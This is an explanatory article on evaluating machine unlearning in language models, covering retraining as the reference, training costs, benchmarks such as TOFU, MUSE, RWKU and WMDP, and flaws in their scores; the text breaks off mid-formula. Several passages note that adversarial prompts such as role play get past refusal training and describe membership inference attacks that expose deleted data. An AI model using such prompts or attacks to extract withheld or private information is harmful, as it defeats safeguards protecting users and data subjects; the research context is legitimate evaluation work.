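# Retraining from scratch as the reference for language model unlearning, and whether models pretrained on filtered data can stand in for it

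## What does it mean to judge unlearning against a retrained model?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained machine learning model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The original test is to train a second model from scratch without those data and check whether the unlearned model can be told apart from it. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, training that second model usually costs too much, so researchers have to use a different comparison or go without one.

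A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first pretrain the model, starting from random weights and using a very large body of text, the corpus. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then computes a loss, which is high when the true next token got a low probability, and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss. After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by continuing the same process on a much smaller set of texts, such as examples of good answers to users' questions.

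Training leaves no record of which document changed which weight, and deleting a document from the corpus does not change the finished model. Each update starts from the weights produced by earlier updates, so an early document affects every later update. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) lists this dependence on earlier updates among the reasons unlearning is hard.

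### Why anyone wants data out of a model

The first reason for unlearning was deletion requests. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) open *Making AI Forget You* with an email that one of them had received from UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million people. Some participants no longer wanted their data used, but researchers had already trained thousands of classifiers on the collection. The European Union's data protection law gives people a related right, the "right to be forgotten". Copyright disputes added a second reason. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) cite lawsuits against OpenAI and GitHub in *MUSE*, a benchmark for unlearning in language models. A third reason, which came later, was to remove dangerous knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) want to remove knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or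 cyber weapons, and they wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions to measure how much of it a model has.

A patient who withdraws wants one record removed, while a developer worried about bioweapons wants an ability removed, whichever texts it came from, and usually has only a sample of those texts. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates these two goals as removing the influence of data and removing a capability. The retraining standard developed around the patient's kind of request, which some researchers now call "untraining" to distinguish it from removing a capability.

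### Forgetting before language models

Cao and Yang coined the term "machine unlearning" in 2015, before large language models, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They applied it to spam filters, malware detectors and recommendation systems. They were motivated by security as well as privacy. If an attacker slips false examples into a malware detector's training data, the operator needs to remove their effect on the detector.

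Cao and Yang already compared an unlearned system with a retrained one. Their measure, which they call completeness, is the share of test inputs on which the two systems give the same prediction, whether or not it is correct. If both systems miss the same piece of malware, completeness does not fall.

The simplest case fits in a few lines. Let the training data be the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 100, and let the "model" be their mean, 112 / 4 = 28. Someone asks for the removal of 100. An operator who has kept the mean and the count need not look at the other three numbers:

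(4 × 28 − 100) / 3 = 12 / 3 = 4

Retraining from scratch gives (2 + 4 + 6) / 3 = 4, the same model. Cao and Yang observed that many learning algorithms depend on their data only through sums like this one. A simple spam filter, for example, counts how many spam messages contain each word, and forgetting a message means subtracting one from each count it had raised. With Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, retraining took over a day and unlearning took less than a second.

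Matching a retrained model does not guarantee that the deleted data stays secret. In the example of the mean, anyone who saw the model before and after the deletion, and knows the counts, can recover the deleted number by computing 4 × 28 − 3 × 4 = 100. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) warn of the same danger in larger models in *Descent-to-Delete*. The usual guarantee concerns the model after deletion and does not cover an attacker who also has the earlier release.

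Each step of training a deep neural network depends on the current weights, and so on all the earlier data, which means the training can't be reduced to a few sums chosen in advance. Bourtoule and colleagues instead sought to reduce the computation that retraining requires. They split the training data into shards, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote. Within each shard, they add the data one slice at a time and save the weights before each new slice. When a person withdraws a record, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contains it, starting from the weights saved before the record's slice was added. The other models were not trained on the record, so they stay unchanged.

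With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight deletion requests on a dataset of shopping records, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Harder tasks had smaller speed-ups and larger accuracy losses. On the image collection ImageNet, the method was 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, although starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the loss to about two points. The operator also has to set up the shards before training begins, so the method can't be used on a model that already exists.

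### The definition

D is the training set. The forget set F is the part of D whose influence somebody wants to remove, and the retain set R is the rest of D. Train is the whole training procedure, so the original model is Train(D). The retrained model is Train(R), which uses the same procedure and settings and leaves out only F. An unlearning procedure starts from the original model, and its output, Unlearn(Train(D), F), should match Train(R).

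The mean of 2, 4 and 6 is always 4, but running Train(R) twice for a neural network gives two different sets of weights. Training starts from random weights, the data arrive in random order, and parallel computations finish in an uncontrolled order. Different weights therefore don't prove that the training data differed, and Bourtoule and colleagues add that two models trained on different data may happen to have the same weights. So comparing the weights of one unlearned model with those of one retrained model provides little evidence of whether the unlearning worked.

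The definition therefore compares the two procedures by their probability distributions over the models they might produce. Exact unlearning, as Ginart and colleagues defined it, means that Unlearn(Train(D), F) produces each possible model with the same probability as Train(R).

It is not enough to require that retraining could have produced the unlearned model. Cao and Yang accepted this standard for randomised algorithms, but an unlearning procedure could meet it by always returning whichever possible retrained model is most like the original. That selection would preserve some information about the deleted data.

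Approximate unlearning allows a stated gap between the two distributions. The best-known version asks that, for every collection M of possible models, both of these hold:

Pr[Train(R) ∈ M] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Unlearn(Train(D), F) ∈ M] + δ

Pr[Unlearn(Train(D), F) ∈ M] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Train(R) ∈ M] + δ

Pr[… ∈ M] is the probability that the procedure's output falls in the collection M. The tolerances ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) are each zero or larger. The two probabilities may differ by a factor of up to e^ε, which is about 1.105 at ε = 0.1, plus a small extra allowance δ, which mostly matters for rare outcomes where the factor alone would fail. For example, if the output of retraining falls in M with probability 0.20, and ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, then the output of unlearning must fall in M with a probability between about 0.17 and 0.23. The condition must hold for every M, including one chosen specifically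 to expose a trace of F.

When both tolerances are zero, the two inequalities force the probabilities to be equal, and the condition is exact unlearning. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that sharded retraining achieves this, provided that people's deletion requests do not depend on the models they have already seen.

In the example of the mean, a quick, approximate deletion might return 4.1 where retraining returns 4. Without randomness, it fails the condition for any δ below 1: if M contains only the value 4, retraining gives a result in M with probability 1 and the approximate deletion does so with probability 0. If the operator instead adds random noise to either result before publishing it, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the two distributions of published values overlap almost entirely. The condition then holds with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.002, but the published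 mean is noisier. Neel and colleagues do much the same with real models. They take a few training steps on the remaining data to bring the weights close to where retraining would have put them, then add noise to mask the remaining difference. Their proofs apply to convex models, whose loss has a single valley, and so don't cover deep networks.

The inequalities come from differential privacy, a method that limits in advance how much any one person's record can affect a result. Unlearning has a different aim. As Bourtoule and colleagues argue, differential privacy has to leave each record a small influence, because a model that no record influenced would have learned nothing. Unlearning is meant to remove all influence of the deleted records without limiting the influence of the others.

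Other measures of distance also work. In *Position*, a paper on the misuse of the word "unlearning", Yoon, Jun and No (2026) write the general condition as a distance no greater than some tolerance. The researcher can measure it between weights or between behaviours, meaning the outputs that models give to a set of prompts. Either way, the comparison is with the model retrained on R. Researchers can realistically compare only behaviour, because nobody can estimate a distribution over whole language models with billions of weights from, at most, a handful of training runs.

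### The methods that need judging

Post-hoc unlearning changes an existing model. Five methods recur in work on language models, though the last, refusal training, predates interest in unlearning and few would call it unlearning.

**Gradient ascent** changes the weights at each step to raise the loss on the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the method is meant to roughly undo the earlier gradient descent. They also show that the model soon starts producing gibberish, because the loss has no upper limit and the updates do not weaken once the model has forgotten an example.

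**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** is their remedy. It trains the model to give forget-set text a lower probability than the original model did, and the updates weaken as the ratio of the new probability to the original falls. The model can still break down, but much more slowly.

**RMU** (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its output. It trains the network to produce large activations in a fixed random direction on forget-set text, and to keep its activations on other text near their old values. According to *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), RMU acts only within a small window of the network's layers.

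**Circuit breaking** trains the model until its activations on harmful text are at right angles to the original model's, instead of pushing them toward a random target (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*). This disrupts a harmful answer partway through. A second loss term keeps activations on harmless text close to the original model's.

**Refusal training** fine-tunes a model to decline dangerous requests but doesn't remove the knowledge needed to answer them. Li and colleagues describe it as the primary safeguard against misuse and note that adversarial prompts can get past it.

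None of these training objectives contains a term for the retrained model. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the methods are designed to do other things: gradient ascent and NPO make certain outputs less likely, manipulating activations makes the model unreliable on certain inputs, and refusal enforces a policy. That seems right about what the methods optimise, but one of them could still produce a model close to the retrained one, and we would have to measure whether it does.

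### Why the target is not zero

A simple way to measure unlearning is to ask the unlearned model questions about the forget set and count how many it gets right. The target is the score of a model retrained without the forget set, which may be above zero.

Suppose the original model correctly answers 80 of 100 questions about the forget set. A retrained model, trained without the forget set, still answers 30, because some of the facts are also in the retain set and it can infer others from related material. Training on the forget set accounts for the remaining 50. An unlearned model that answers 28 is two questions away from the retrained model's score. One that answers none is 30 away, as far off as a model that still answers 60.

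Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) write in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that the classic definition requires removing only the additional knowledge that a model gained by training on the forget set. They give the example of a photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair". A model may memorise the label, but a retrained model would never produce it, so unlearning should change the answer. If the forget set contains an ordinary cat photograph with the right label, a retrained model will most likely still recognise the cat because it has learned from all the other cat photographs, and the unlearned model should too.

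Retrained models can also vary by chance. If three retrained models that differ only in their random starting points answered 27, 30 and 33 of the questions, an unlearned model that answered 28 would be as close to them as they are to each other.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with seven billion weights, on BBC news articles that appeared after its release, once with the forget set and once without. They therefore repeated only the fine-tuning stage to produce their retrained model. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how much their wording overlapped with the correct answer, so a score of 33 does not mean that a third of the answers were right.

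| Model (news articles) | Questions on the forget set | Questions on the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on the retain set | 31.0 | 27.3 |

The retrained model keeps about half of the original score on articles it never saw. The same happens with the Harry Potter novels, where the original model scores 59.4 and a model whose fine-tuning data included a fan encyclopaedia but not the novels scores 28.9. Choosing the method with the lowest forget-set score in the table would favour gradient ascent or NPO, both of which have destroyed the model. *MUSE* treats lower forget-set scores as better even though it has a retrained model to compare with, and Yoon and colleagues criticise it for this.

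For dangerous knowledge, a developer may reasonably prefer a result of 0 to one of 33, but that is a different goal from matching a model that never saw the data. For a patient's record, overshooting does harm because an attacker can run a membership inference test, which uses a model's loss on a text to judge whether the text was in the training data. An unusually low loss reveals that it was, and so does an unusually high one, since only a text that somebody has tried to remove would have such a high loss.

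This kind of test reveals a difference between the retrained model and the method in the last row of the table, gradient ascent plus training on the retain set, even though their scores were close (33.1 and 31.0). Lee and colleagues measured how well such a test separates the forget-set articles from similar articles that no model had seen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and both 0 and 1 are perfect separation. The retrained model scored 0.47 and the original model almost exactly 0. Gradient ascent plus training on the retain set scored about 0.98, calculated from their figures, so the test separates the articles nearly as completely as it does for the original model, but in the opposite direction.

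## Why do most language model papers have no retrained model to compare with?

Most researchers cannot afford to train a large language model a second time, and most cannot get the text that its developer used. Even a developer with both the money and the text seldom knows which documents are the source of the knowledge the model should forget.

### The cost of training

A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes 6 × weights × tokens arithmetic operations. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

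O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. For one of these models the rule gives:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

An Nvidia H100, a chip many developers use for training, can perform up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At an average of 40% of that speed, one chip would take about 16,000 hours, or 22 months, to train the model. Eighty chips would take a little over eight days. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, puts the rental price at around $2 per chip per hour, so the training would cost about $32,000.

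Many research groups could pay that cost once. But one retrained model does not show how much retrained models vary by chance, and each new forget set needs its own retrained model. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also cheap for their size, because O'Brien and colleagues did not try to compete with the best models of 6.9 billion weights, and training the same network on ten times as much text costs ten times as much.

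Frontier models cost far more to train. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours, at a cost of $490 million, to train Grok 4, which it released in 2025. The run took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 22,000 times as many as the small model above. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Other frontier models take less computation. Anthropic announced on 4 December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. A model at that limit would still take about 70 million H100-hours at 40% of full speed, or roughly $140 million at the same rental price. A company is very unlikely to spend that much to check whether it handled one deletion request properly.

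Sharded retraining was supposed to reduce the computation needed for retraining, but Lizzo and Heck (2026) say in *Unlearning in LLMs* that it is rarely practical for modern language models, partly because it needs much more storage.

### The missing corpus

Academic papers on unlearning mostly use open-weight models, which anyone can download. Few developers of these models also publish the training text, as Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out in *RWKU*. Without that text, outside researchers can't remove the forget set and retrain a model on the rest, the retain set. Yoon and colleagues add that the original training pipeline and the records of where the data came from may also be unavailable.

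An outsider with enough money could pretrain a new model on a public corpus, but all of its training text would differ from the unlearned model's, so a gap between the two would reveal little about the forget set. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by training every model in their comparison themselves on a public corpus, with and without the text they wanted to exclude.

A company that unlearns something from its own model has the corpus, but it may not be able to identify the forget set.

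### No list of what to leave out

When a patient withdraws from UK Biobank, the staff can find that patient's record. Nobody has a list of the training texts to remove for a request such as "forget Stephen King", an example Jin and colleagues use. A model could have learned where King was born from an encyclopaedia, a newspaper profile, the back cover of a novel and many forum posts. Jin and colleagues describe finding all the sources of one piece of knowledge as very difficult.

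Researchers have to decide what counts as data to forget before they can search for it. Yoon and colleagues observe that "forget Stephen King" could cover the facts of his life, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. They also ask whether a model made to forget that Paris is the capital of France should stop stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Each answer gives a different forget set and so a different retrained model, and a larger budget would not settle which one is the right reference.

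Dangerous knowledge has the same problem, since a textbook chapter on how viruses spread is useful to a doctor and possibly to an attacker. A developer could filter the corpus with a word list or a trained classifier and retrain on the rest, but the result would depend on which documents the filter removed.

A survey by Liu and colleagues identifies at least four studies that aimed for behaviour close to a retrained model's but could not check whether they had achieved it, because retraining was impractical. The benchmarks TOFU and MUSE avoid all three obstacles by first fine-tuning a model on a small, known set of texts, so a researcher only has to repeat the fine-tuning to get a retrained model.

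### What papers report instead

In most papers, researchers ask the unlearned model about the topic and measure how often, or how badly, it fails to give the right answer. This measure can be called an output-failure score, and more failure counts as more forgetting. The score may be based on the share of correct answers, the overlap in wording with the correct answer, or the probability that the model assigns to that answer. Researchers also ask questions on other topics to check that the model still works.

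WMDP, a set of questions on weapons-related knowledge, is a simple example. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues wanted to be able to publish the questions, so they chose knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the truly dangerous information, and had experts from at least two organisations check each question. One biology question is about the difficulty of producing a genetic system for large viruses such as SARS-CoV-2. The set originally had 4,157 questions and now has 3,668, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on an unlearning method: 1,987 on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. An unlearning method does well if it lowers accuracy on these questions without lowering scores on MMLU, an exam-style test of 57 subjects, or MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

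WMDP has no reference model because the knowledge it covers comes from ordinary pretraining, and researchers apply their methods directly to a downloaded model. Li and colleagues supply scientific papers and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub for the methods to work with, but these are only a sample of the topic, and researchers can't tell from them which documents a particular model learned it from. A model that had never read a dangerous paper might or might not score well above the 25% expected from guessing, by reasoning from general biology. Without such a model, nobody knows what score to aim for, so researchers prefer a lower one.

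RWKU covers facts about 200 famous people, whom Jin and colleagues picked by the number of views of their Wikipedia pages. It has 13,131 test items:

- 3,268 sentences with a blank to fill in
- 2,879 ordinary questions
- 6,984 adversarial prompts, which use tricks such as role play or asking a question in reverse

Jin and colleagues generated the items with GPT-4 and used Llama 3, an open-weight model with eight billion weights, to select questions it could already answer. They score answers by their overlap with the correct wording, with lower scores being better. Another 11,379 items test knowledge closely related to each person, to detect methods that remove too much.

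An unlearning method is given only the original model and the person's name, usually with a brief description. Jin and colleagues chose this setting because real users would not have the source documents either, and because giving a model private text to unlearn could leak the text again. If a method needs text, the model can first generate some about the person.

All three obstacles to a reference model apply to RWKU. The corpora its models were trained on are not public, and nobody has listed the documents about each of the 200 people. Retraining once per person would also be expensive. Even for the small model in *Deep Ignorance*, 200 runs would take 3.2 million H100-hours and cost about $6.4 million.

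The lack of a retrained model also affects RWKU's membership inference tests. Jin and colleagues treat a higher loss on text about the person as better evidence of forgetting. But once the loss exceeds a retrained model's, it starts to reveal the deletion, and RWKU has no way to measure when that happens.

### How few benchmarks the field relies on

Much of the literature uses a few of these tests. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked at 72 papers from 2024 in a public list of work on unlearning in language models. They found that 82% used one set of questions about what the model should forget and another about what it should keep. Almost half used at least one of the same five benchmarks, and these papers received about 80% of all the citations. TOFU or WMDP was used in 31% of the 72 papers. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge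 that the list may reflect its curators' interests, and their review covers only one year. But the 2026 survey by Lizzo and Heck describes similar practice and includes TOFU, WMDP and RWKU among the common benchmarks.

Of the five benchmarks, only TOFU comes with a retrained model, and some researchers who use TOFU leave that model out. Yoon and colleagues examined how four leading benchmarks define success:

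| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Retrained model included? | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Invented authors | Yes | Answer probabilities close to the retrained model's |
| *MUSE* | News articles or Harry Potter novels | Yes | Lower scores on questions and recitation; on membership inference, a result close to the retrained model's |
| RWKU | Facts about famous people | No | Lower scores |
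| WMDP | Weapons-related knowledge | No | Lower accuracy |

They report that several later papers keep TOFU's questions, drop the retrained model and count a method as successful when the model no longer reproduces the answers. They name two, by Yuan and colleagues and by Wuerkaixi and colleagues, both from 2025. Two papers are too few to show how common the practice is, but the confusion also appears in at least one survey. Lizzo and Heck describe TOFU's main score as a comparison between the unlearned model and the original model, in which a close match means strong forgetting. TOFU actually compares the unlearned model with the retrained model. Taken literally, the survey's description would give the best possible score to a method that changed nothing.

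### Why these scores favour refusal

A developer could train the original model to reply "I don't know" whenever the topic comes up. An output-failure score would rank that model above a retrained one that still answers some of the questions, even though all the knowledge may still be in its weights. The questions on other topics would detect a model that had broken down completely, but not one that refused only on the chosen topic.

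Yoon and colleagues argue that this has steered research toward methods that block answers, because the benchmarks reward blocking. "Better unlearning" then often means more reliable blocking. In their example, a company trains a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission and later has to remove them. If the model refuses to repeat the solutions, it gets a perfect output-failure score, but it may still solve new problems better than it would have without the stolen data. A model retrained without that data would not have this advantage.

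The problem is worse when a benchmark does not say which training text to remove, because the test questions are then the only definition of what the model should forget. Thaker and colleagues warn that researchers must then look at the test to know what to remove, and so end up fitting their methods to it.

RWKU's results fit this account. After unlearning, models revealed more in response to adversarial prompts and fill-in-the-blank sentences than to plain questions, so the score depends heavily on the form of the prompt. But a retrained model might also fill in some of the blanks, so we can't tell from these results how much of the remaining knowledge is a failure of unlearning.

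### When not answering is enough

Developers sometimes have good reason to care only about a model's answers. If the harm comes from a user reading instructions for making a pathogen, a model that never gives those instructions prevents the harm, whatever remains in its weights. A retrained model could be the wrong target here, because it might still answer some dangerous questions using what it learned from documents in the retain set. Yoon and colleagues agree that withholding answers is valuable, and often sufficient when the aim is to control outputs, but they object to calling it unlearning.

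Output-failure scores are also practical because they need only a model and a list of questions. Researchers outside the large companies can compute them and compare many methods on the same test. Li and colleagues had in mind a company that keeps its weights private. It could remove hazardous knowledge from a model before offering it to the public and give approved virologists or security professionals the unrestricted version, so the public model's lost knowledge would matter less.

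This defence depends on what users can do. The test questions have to resemble the ways people will really try to get the information, which is a reason to include adversarial prompts, as RWKU does. The defence is weaker for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can train them further. Li and colleagues themselves warned that testing on WMDP alone could create a "false sense of model safety", but Thaker and colleagues found four papers that tested unlearning only on WMDP.

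A patient who withdraws from a medical study asks that their record no longer be used or disclosed, so stopping disclosure alone does not meet the request, however expensive retraining is. Yoon and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers without a retrained model either name and justify a substitute, such as a smaller retraining experiment, or claim only that their method stops the model from disclosing the information.

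## What can be learned from retraining only the fine-tuning stage?

Researchers who cannot repeat pretraining can still repeat fine-tuning, which may take only minutes. They fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on a small set of texts that it has never seen. This copy serves as the original model, to which they apply the unlearning method. They fine-tune a second copy of the pretrained model on the same texts minus the forget set and use it as the reference model.

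If the forget set was not in the pretraining corpus, retraining only the fine-tuning stage without it produces a true retrained reference model, because retraining from scratch would begin with the same pretraining. The compromise is that this limits the study to a small number of facts that the model learned last and that appear in texts the researcher can identify exactly.

### Two hundred invented authors

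Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, made sure the facts were new by inventing them. They had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors. In a trial run, GPT-4 gave most of the authors birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers". To avoid these patterns, the researchers fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance.

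Two models, Llama 2 and the smaller Phi-1.5, were fine-tuned on the 4,000 questions and answers. Llama 2's answers contained about 36% of the correct wording before fine-tuning and 98% afterwards. The forget set contains the questions about 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (40, 200 or 400 questions), and each size has its own reference model.

Maini and colleagues compare models by how strongly they prefer true answers to false ones. One question is about the genre in which an author called Carmen Montenegro mostly writes. The true answer is historical fiction, and a false answer on the same template is romance. Each question has five false answers, and its truth ratio is:

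average of P(false answer)^(1/length) ÷ P(reworded true answer)^(1/length)

P is the probability the model gives an answer after the question, and length is the number of tokens in the answer. The power 1/length turns P into a typical probability per token, so long answers don't score lower just for being long. The true answer has to be reworded because fine-tuning makes the exact training sentence more likely than other sentences with the same meaning.

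Suppose the original model gives the reworded true answer a typical probability of 0.6 per token and the false answers 0.3 on average, so its truth ratio is 0.5. A reference model that was never trained on text about Montenegro might give 0.32 and 0.30, for a ratio of about 0.94.

The researcher then compares all the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set with all the reference model's, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every value x, the researcher calculates the share of each model's ratios at or below x. The gap D is the largest difference between the two shares at any x. If 70% of the unlearned model's ratios are at or below 0.8, and only 45% of the reference model's are, D is at least 0.25.

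The test turns D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this p-value "forget quality" and count the two models as different if it falls below the common threshold of 0.05. A high p-value counts as success here, whereas researchers usually hope for a low one as evidence of a difference. But a high p-value may only mean that there were too few questions to detect a difference.

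### The same gap can pass one test and fail another

With n truth ratios from one model and m from the other, the test finds a difference at the 5% level if:

D > 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

The right-hand side is 1.36 × √(80 / 1,600), or about 0.30, for two samples of 40, and about 0.10 for two samples of 400. An unlearned model with a gap of 0.20 therefore passes when the forget set covers two authors but fails when it covers twenty.

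This affects TOFU's published results. The table compares the reference models with the original model before any unlearning and with the pretrained Llama 2, which had not been trained on text about any of TOFU's fictitious authors. The gaps in the last two columns are derived from the p-values Maini and colleagues report.

| Forget set | Questions | Gap needed to find a difference | Original model's gap | Pretrained model's gap |
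|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 authors | 40 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 10 authors | 200 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| 20 authors | 400 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

From the smallest forget set to the largest, the original model's gap shrinks, but its p-value falls from 0.0005 to about 10⁻¹⁹. Forget quality therefore can't be compared across forget sets of different sizes. Reporting D as well would be more informative.

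At the threshold Maini and colleagues use, the pretrained model is indistinguishable from the reference models only on the smallest forget set, where its gap is widest. It fails the other two tests, with p-values of 0.030 and 0.003, although they describe it as indistinguishable. It probably differs because the reference models had been trained on questions about the other authors and the pretrained model had not. Not having seen the forget set is therefore not enough to match a retrained model, which has also learned from the retain set.

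The test also doesn't account for which question each ratio belongs to. An unlearned model could retain ten facts that are missing from the reference model, fail to produce ten others that the reference model can guess, and still pass.

### What the first methods achieved on TOFU

Maini and colleagues tried four methods: gradient ascent, two variants that also use the retain set, and training the model to give answers like "I don't know". With the smallest forget set, none reached a p-value of 0.05 on either model. Increasing the number of passes over the data from five to ten did not help Phi-1.5.

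Some methods did reach high p-values on the larger forget sets, but by then the models were unusable. A model that writes gibberish may assign similarly low probabilities to true and false answers, which gives it truth ratios like the reference model's. Maini and colleagues therefore report a second score for how well the model still answers questions about the retained authors, real authors and general facts. It combines nine measurements so that a single very low one pulls the whole score down.

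These results date from January 2024, and later methods do better. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) trains an assistant model to remember the forget set and subtracts its predictions from the original model's. The method reached a forget quality of 0.99 on the smallest forget set, which has 40 questions. This score is a p-value, and at that sample size it corresponds to a gap of 0.10. The same gap on 400 questions would give a p-value of about 0.04 and count as a failure.

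### News articles and novels

*MUSE* uses real texts, BBC articles and Harry Potter novels, rather than invented biographies, which few people will ask a company to delete. For the novels, Lee and colleagues chose a model whose pretraining data did not include the books. Only one of their six criteria defines success using the reference model.

| Criterion | What the researchers measure | How they use the reference model |
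|---|---|---|
| No recitation | Overlap with the true continuation of a forget-set passage | For comparison; lower is better |
| No knowledge | Answers to questions about the forget set | For comparison; lower is better |
| No privacy leakage | Success of a membership inference test | In the formula |
| Preserved usefulness | Answers to questions about the retain set | For comparison, and to decide when to stop unlearning |
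| Large requests | Usefulness as the forget set grows | Not in the definition |
| Repeated requests | Usefulness after several deletions in a row | Not in the definition |

The privacy formula subtracts the reference model's score on the membership inference test from the unlearned model's score, then divides by the reference model's score. The reference model is needed because the forget set may differ slightly from the unseen texts for reasons unrelated to training, so even a model trained on neither might not score exactly 0.5. On the news articles, gradient ascent plus training on the retain set has a leakage of (0.98 − 0.47) / 0.47, or about 108%, while Lee and colleagues accept at most 5% in either direction.

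None of the eight tested methods met every criterion. NPO combined with training on the retain set had especially uneven results, nearly stopping the model from reciting the news articles but leaving most of its knowledge of them in place. The resulting model scored 1.2 on recitation, compared with 20.8 for the reference model, but 54.6 on questions about the articles, compared with the reference model's 33.1. With gradient ascent, NPO and their variants, the model's usefulness also declined as the news forget set grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and tended to decline with each of four successive unlearning requests.

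*MUSE* tests what a model knows about each forget set with 100 questions. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used software to extract individual facts from the texts, and estimated that the questions cover 0.8% of the facts in the news forget set and 7.1% of those in the novels. They also found that about a third of the facts in each forget set appear in the retain set. These figures are approximate because the software finds only exact matches, and two matching facts can mean different things in context.

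A benchmark that rewards wrong answers penalises an unlearned model for knowing facts that appear in both the forget set and the retain set. Jiang and colleagues found that including these shared facts raised one measure of remaining knowledge from 19.7% to 26.1%. Comparing the unlearned model with a reference model avoids this mistake because the reference model learned the same facts from the retain set.

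*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that fine-tuning a model on the retain set alone may teach it about a forget set it has never seen, which is a problem for anyone who wants the knowledge itself gone. For example, the Harry Potter reference model's score on questions about the novels depends partly on the decision to keep the fan encyclopaedia in the retain set.

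### Bringing back the right answer

*TOFU* and *MUSE* mostly measure the loss of knowledge. But if the forget set contains falsehoods, a model that never saw it would know more than one trained on it. *RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether unlearning could restore the correct knowledge.

Llama 3 initially had an accuracy of about 66% on 1,051 facts about 50 famous people. It was then trained further on 3,000 passages with false facts, for example that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. In one version of the experiment, where each passage also contained four true facts about unrelated subjects, the training lowered accuracy to 45.7%. The unlearning methods received the false passages and some general web text, but not the correct facts about the 50 people.

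The reference model costs nothing here. The false passages came last, so the model without them is simply Llama 3 before the extra training.

NPO brought accuracy back to 63.4%, almost the original level, while gradient ascent lowered it further, to 35.3%. A third method, which pushes the model's predictions on the false passages away from their current values, left accuracy at 42.0%. The next table shows what happened to the questions that Llama 3 answered correctly before training on the false passages and wrongly afterward.

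| Method | Correct answer returned | New wrong answer | Same false answer as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% |
| Pushing predictions away | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% |

An output-failure score that checked only whether the false answer was gone would give NPO 94% and gradient ascent 88%. Comparing both with the earlier model shows that the two methods had very different effects, with gradient ascent mostly replacing one wrong answer with another.

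NPO was less successful at restoring facts on which Llama 3 had originally been less accurate, such as a person's cause of death, than facts on which it had been more accurate, such as citizenship. In a harsher test, Rezaei and colleagues replaced common names in ordinary encyclopaedia passages with the names of five of the famous people, changing "John" to "Mandela", for example. Accuracy on those five people fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and no method raised it above 32.4%.

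The set-up also made recovery easier than it might be elsewhere. Training on the false passages and unlearning them changed the same small set of weights, which were added to the network using a technique called LoRA. The rest of the network stayed fixed, so it kept the original knowledge. If the falsehoods had been spread through pretraining, the model might never have learned the correct facts, and unlearning could not have recovered them.

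### One run or several?

Most experiments of this kind use one original model and one reference model. Each depends partly on its seed, the number that determines random choices such as the order of the training data. In *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) measured how much unlearning results depend on the original model's seed.

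For image classifiers, they trained 75 original models in each setting and ran each unlearning method ten times on each. If a researcher trains I original models and unlearns each one J times, the variance of the average result is:

(training variance + unlearning variance / J) / I

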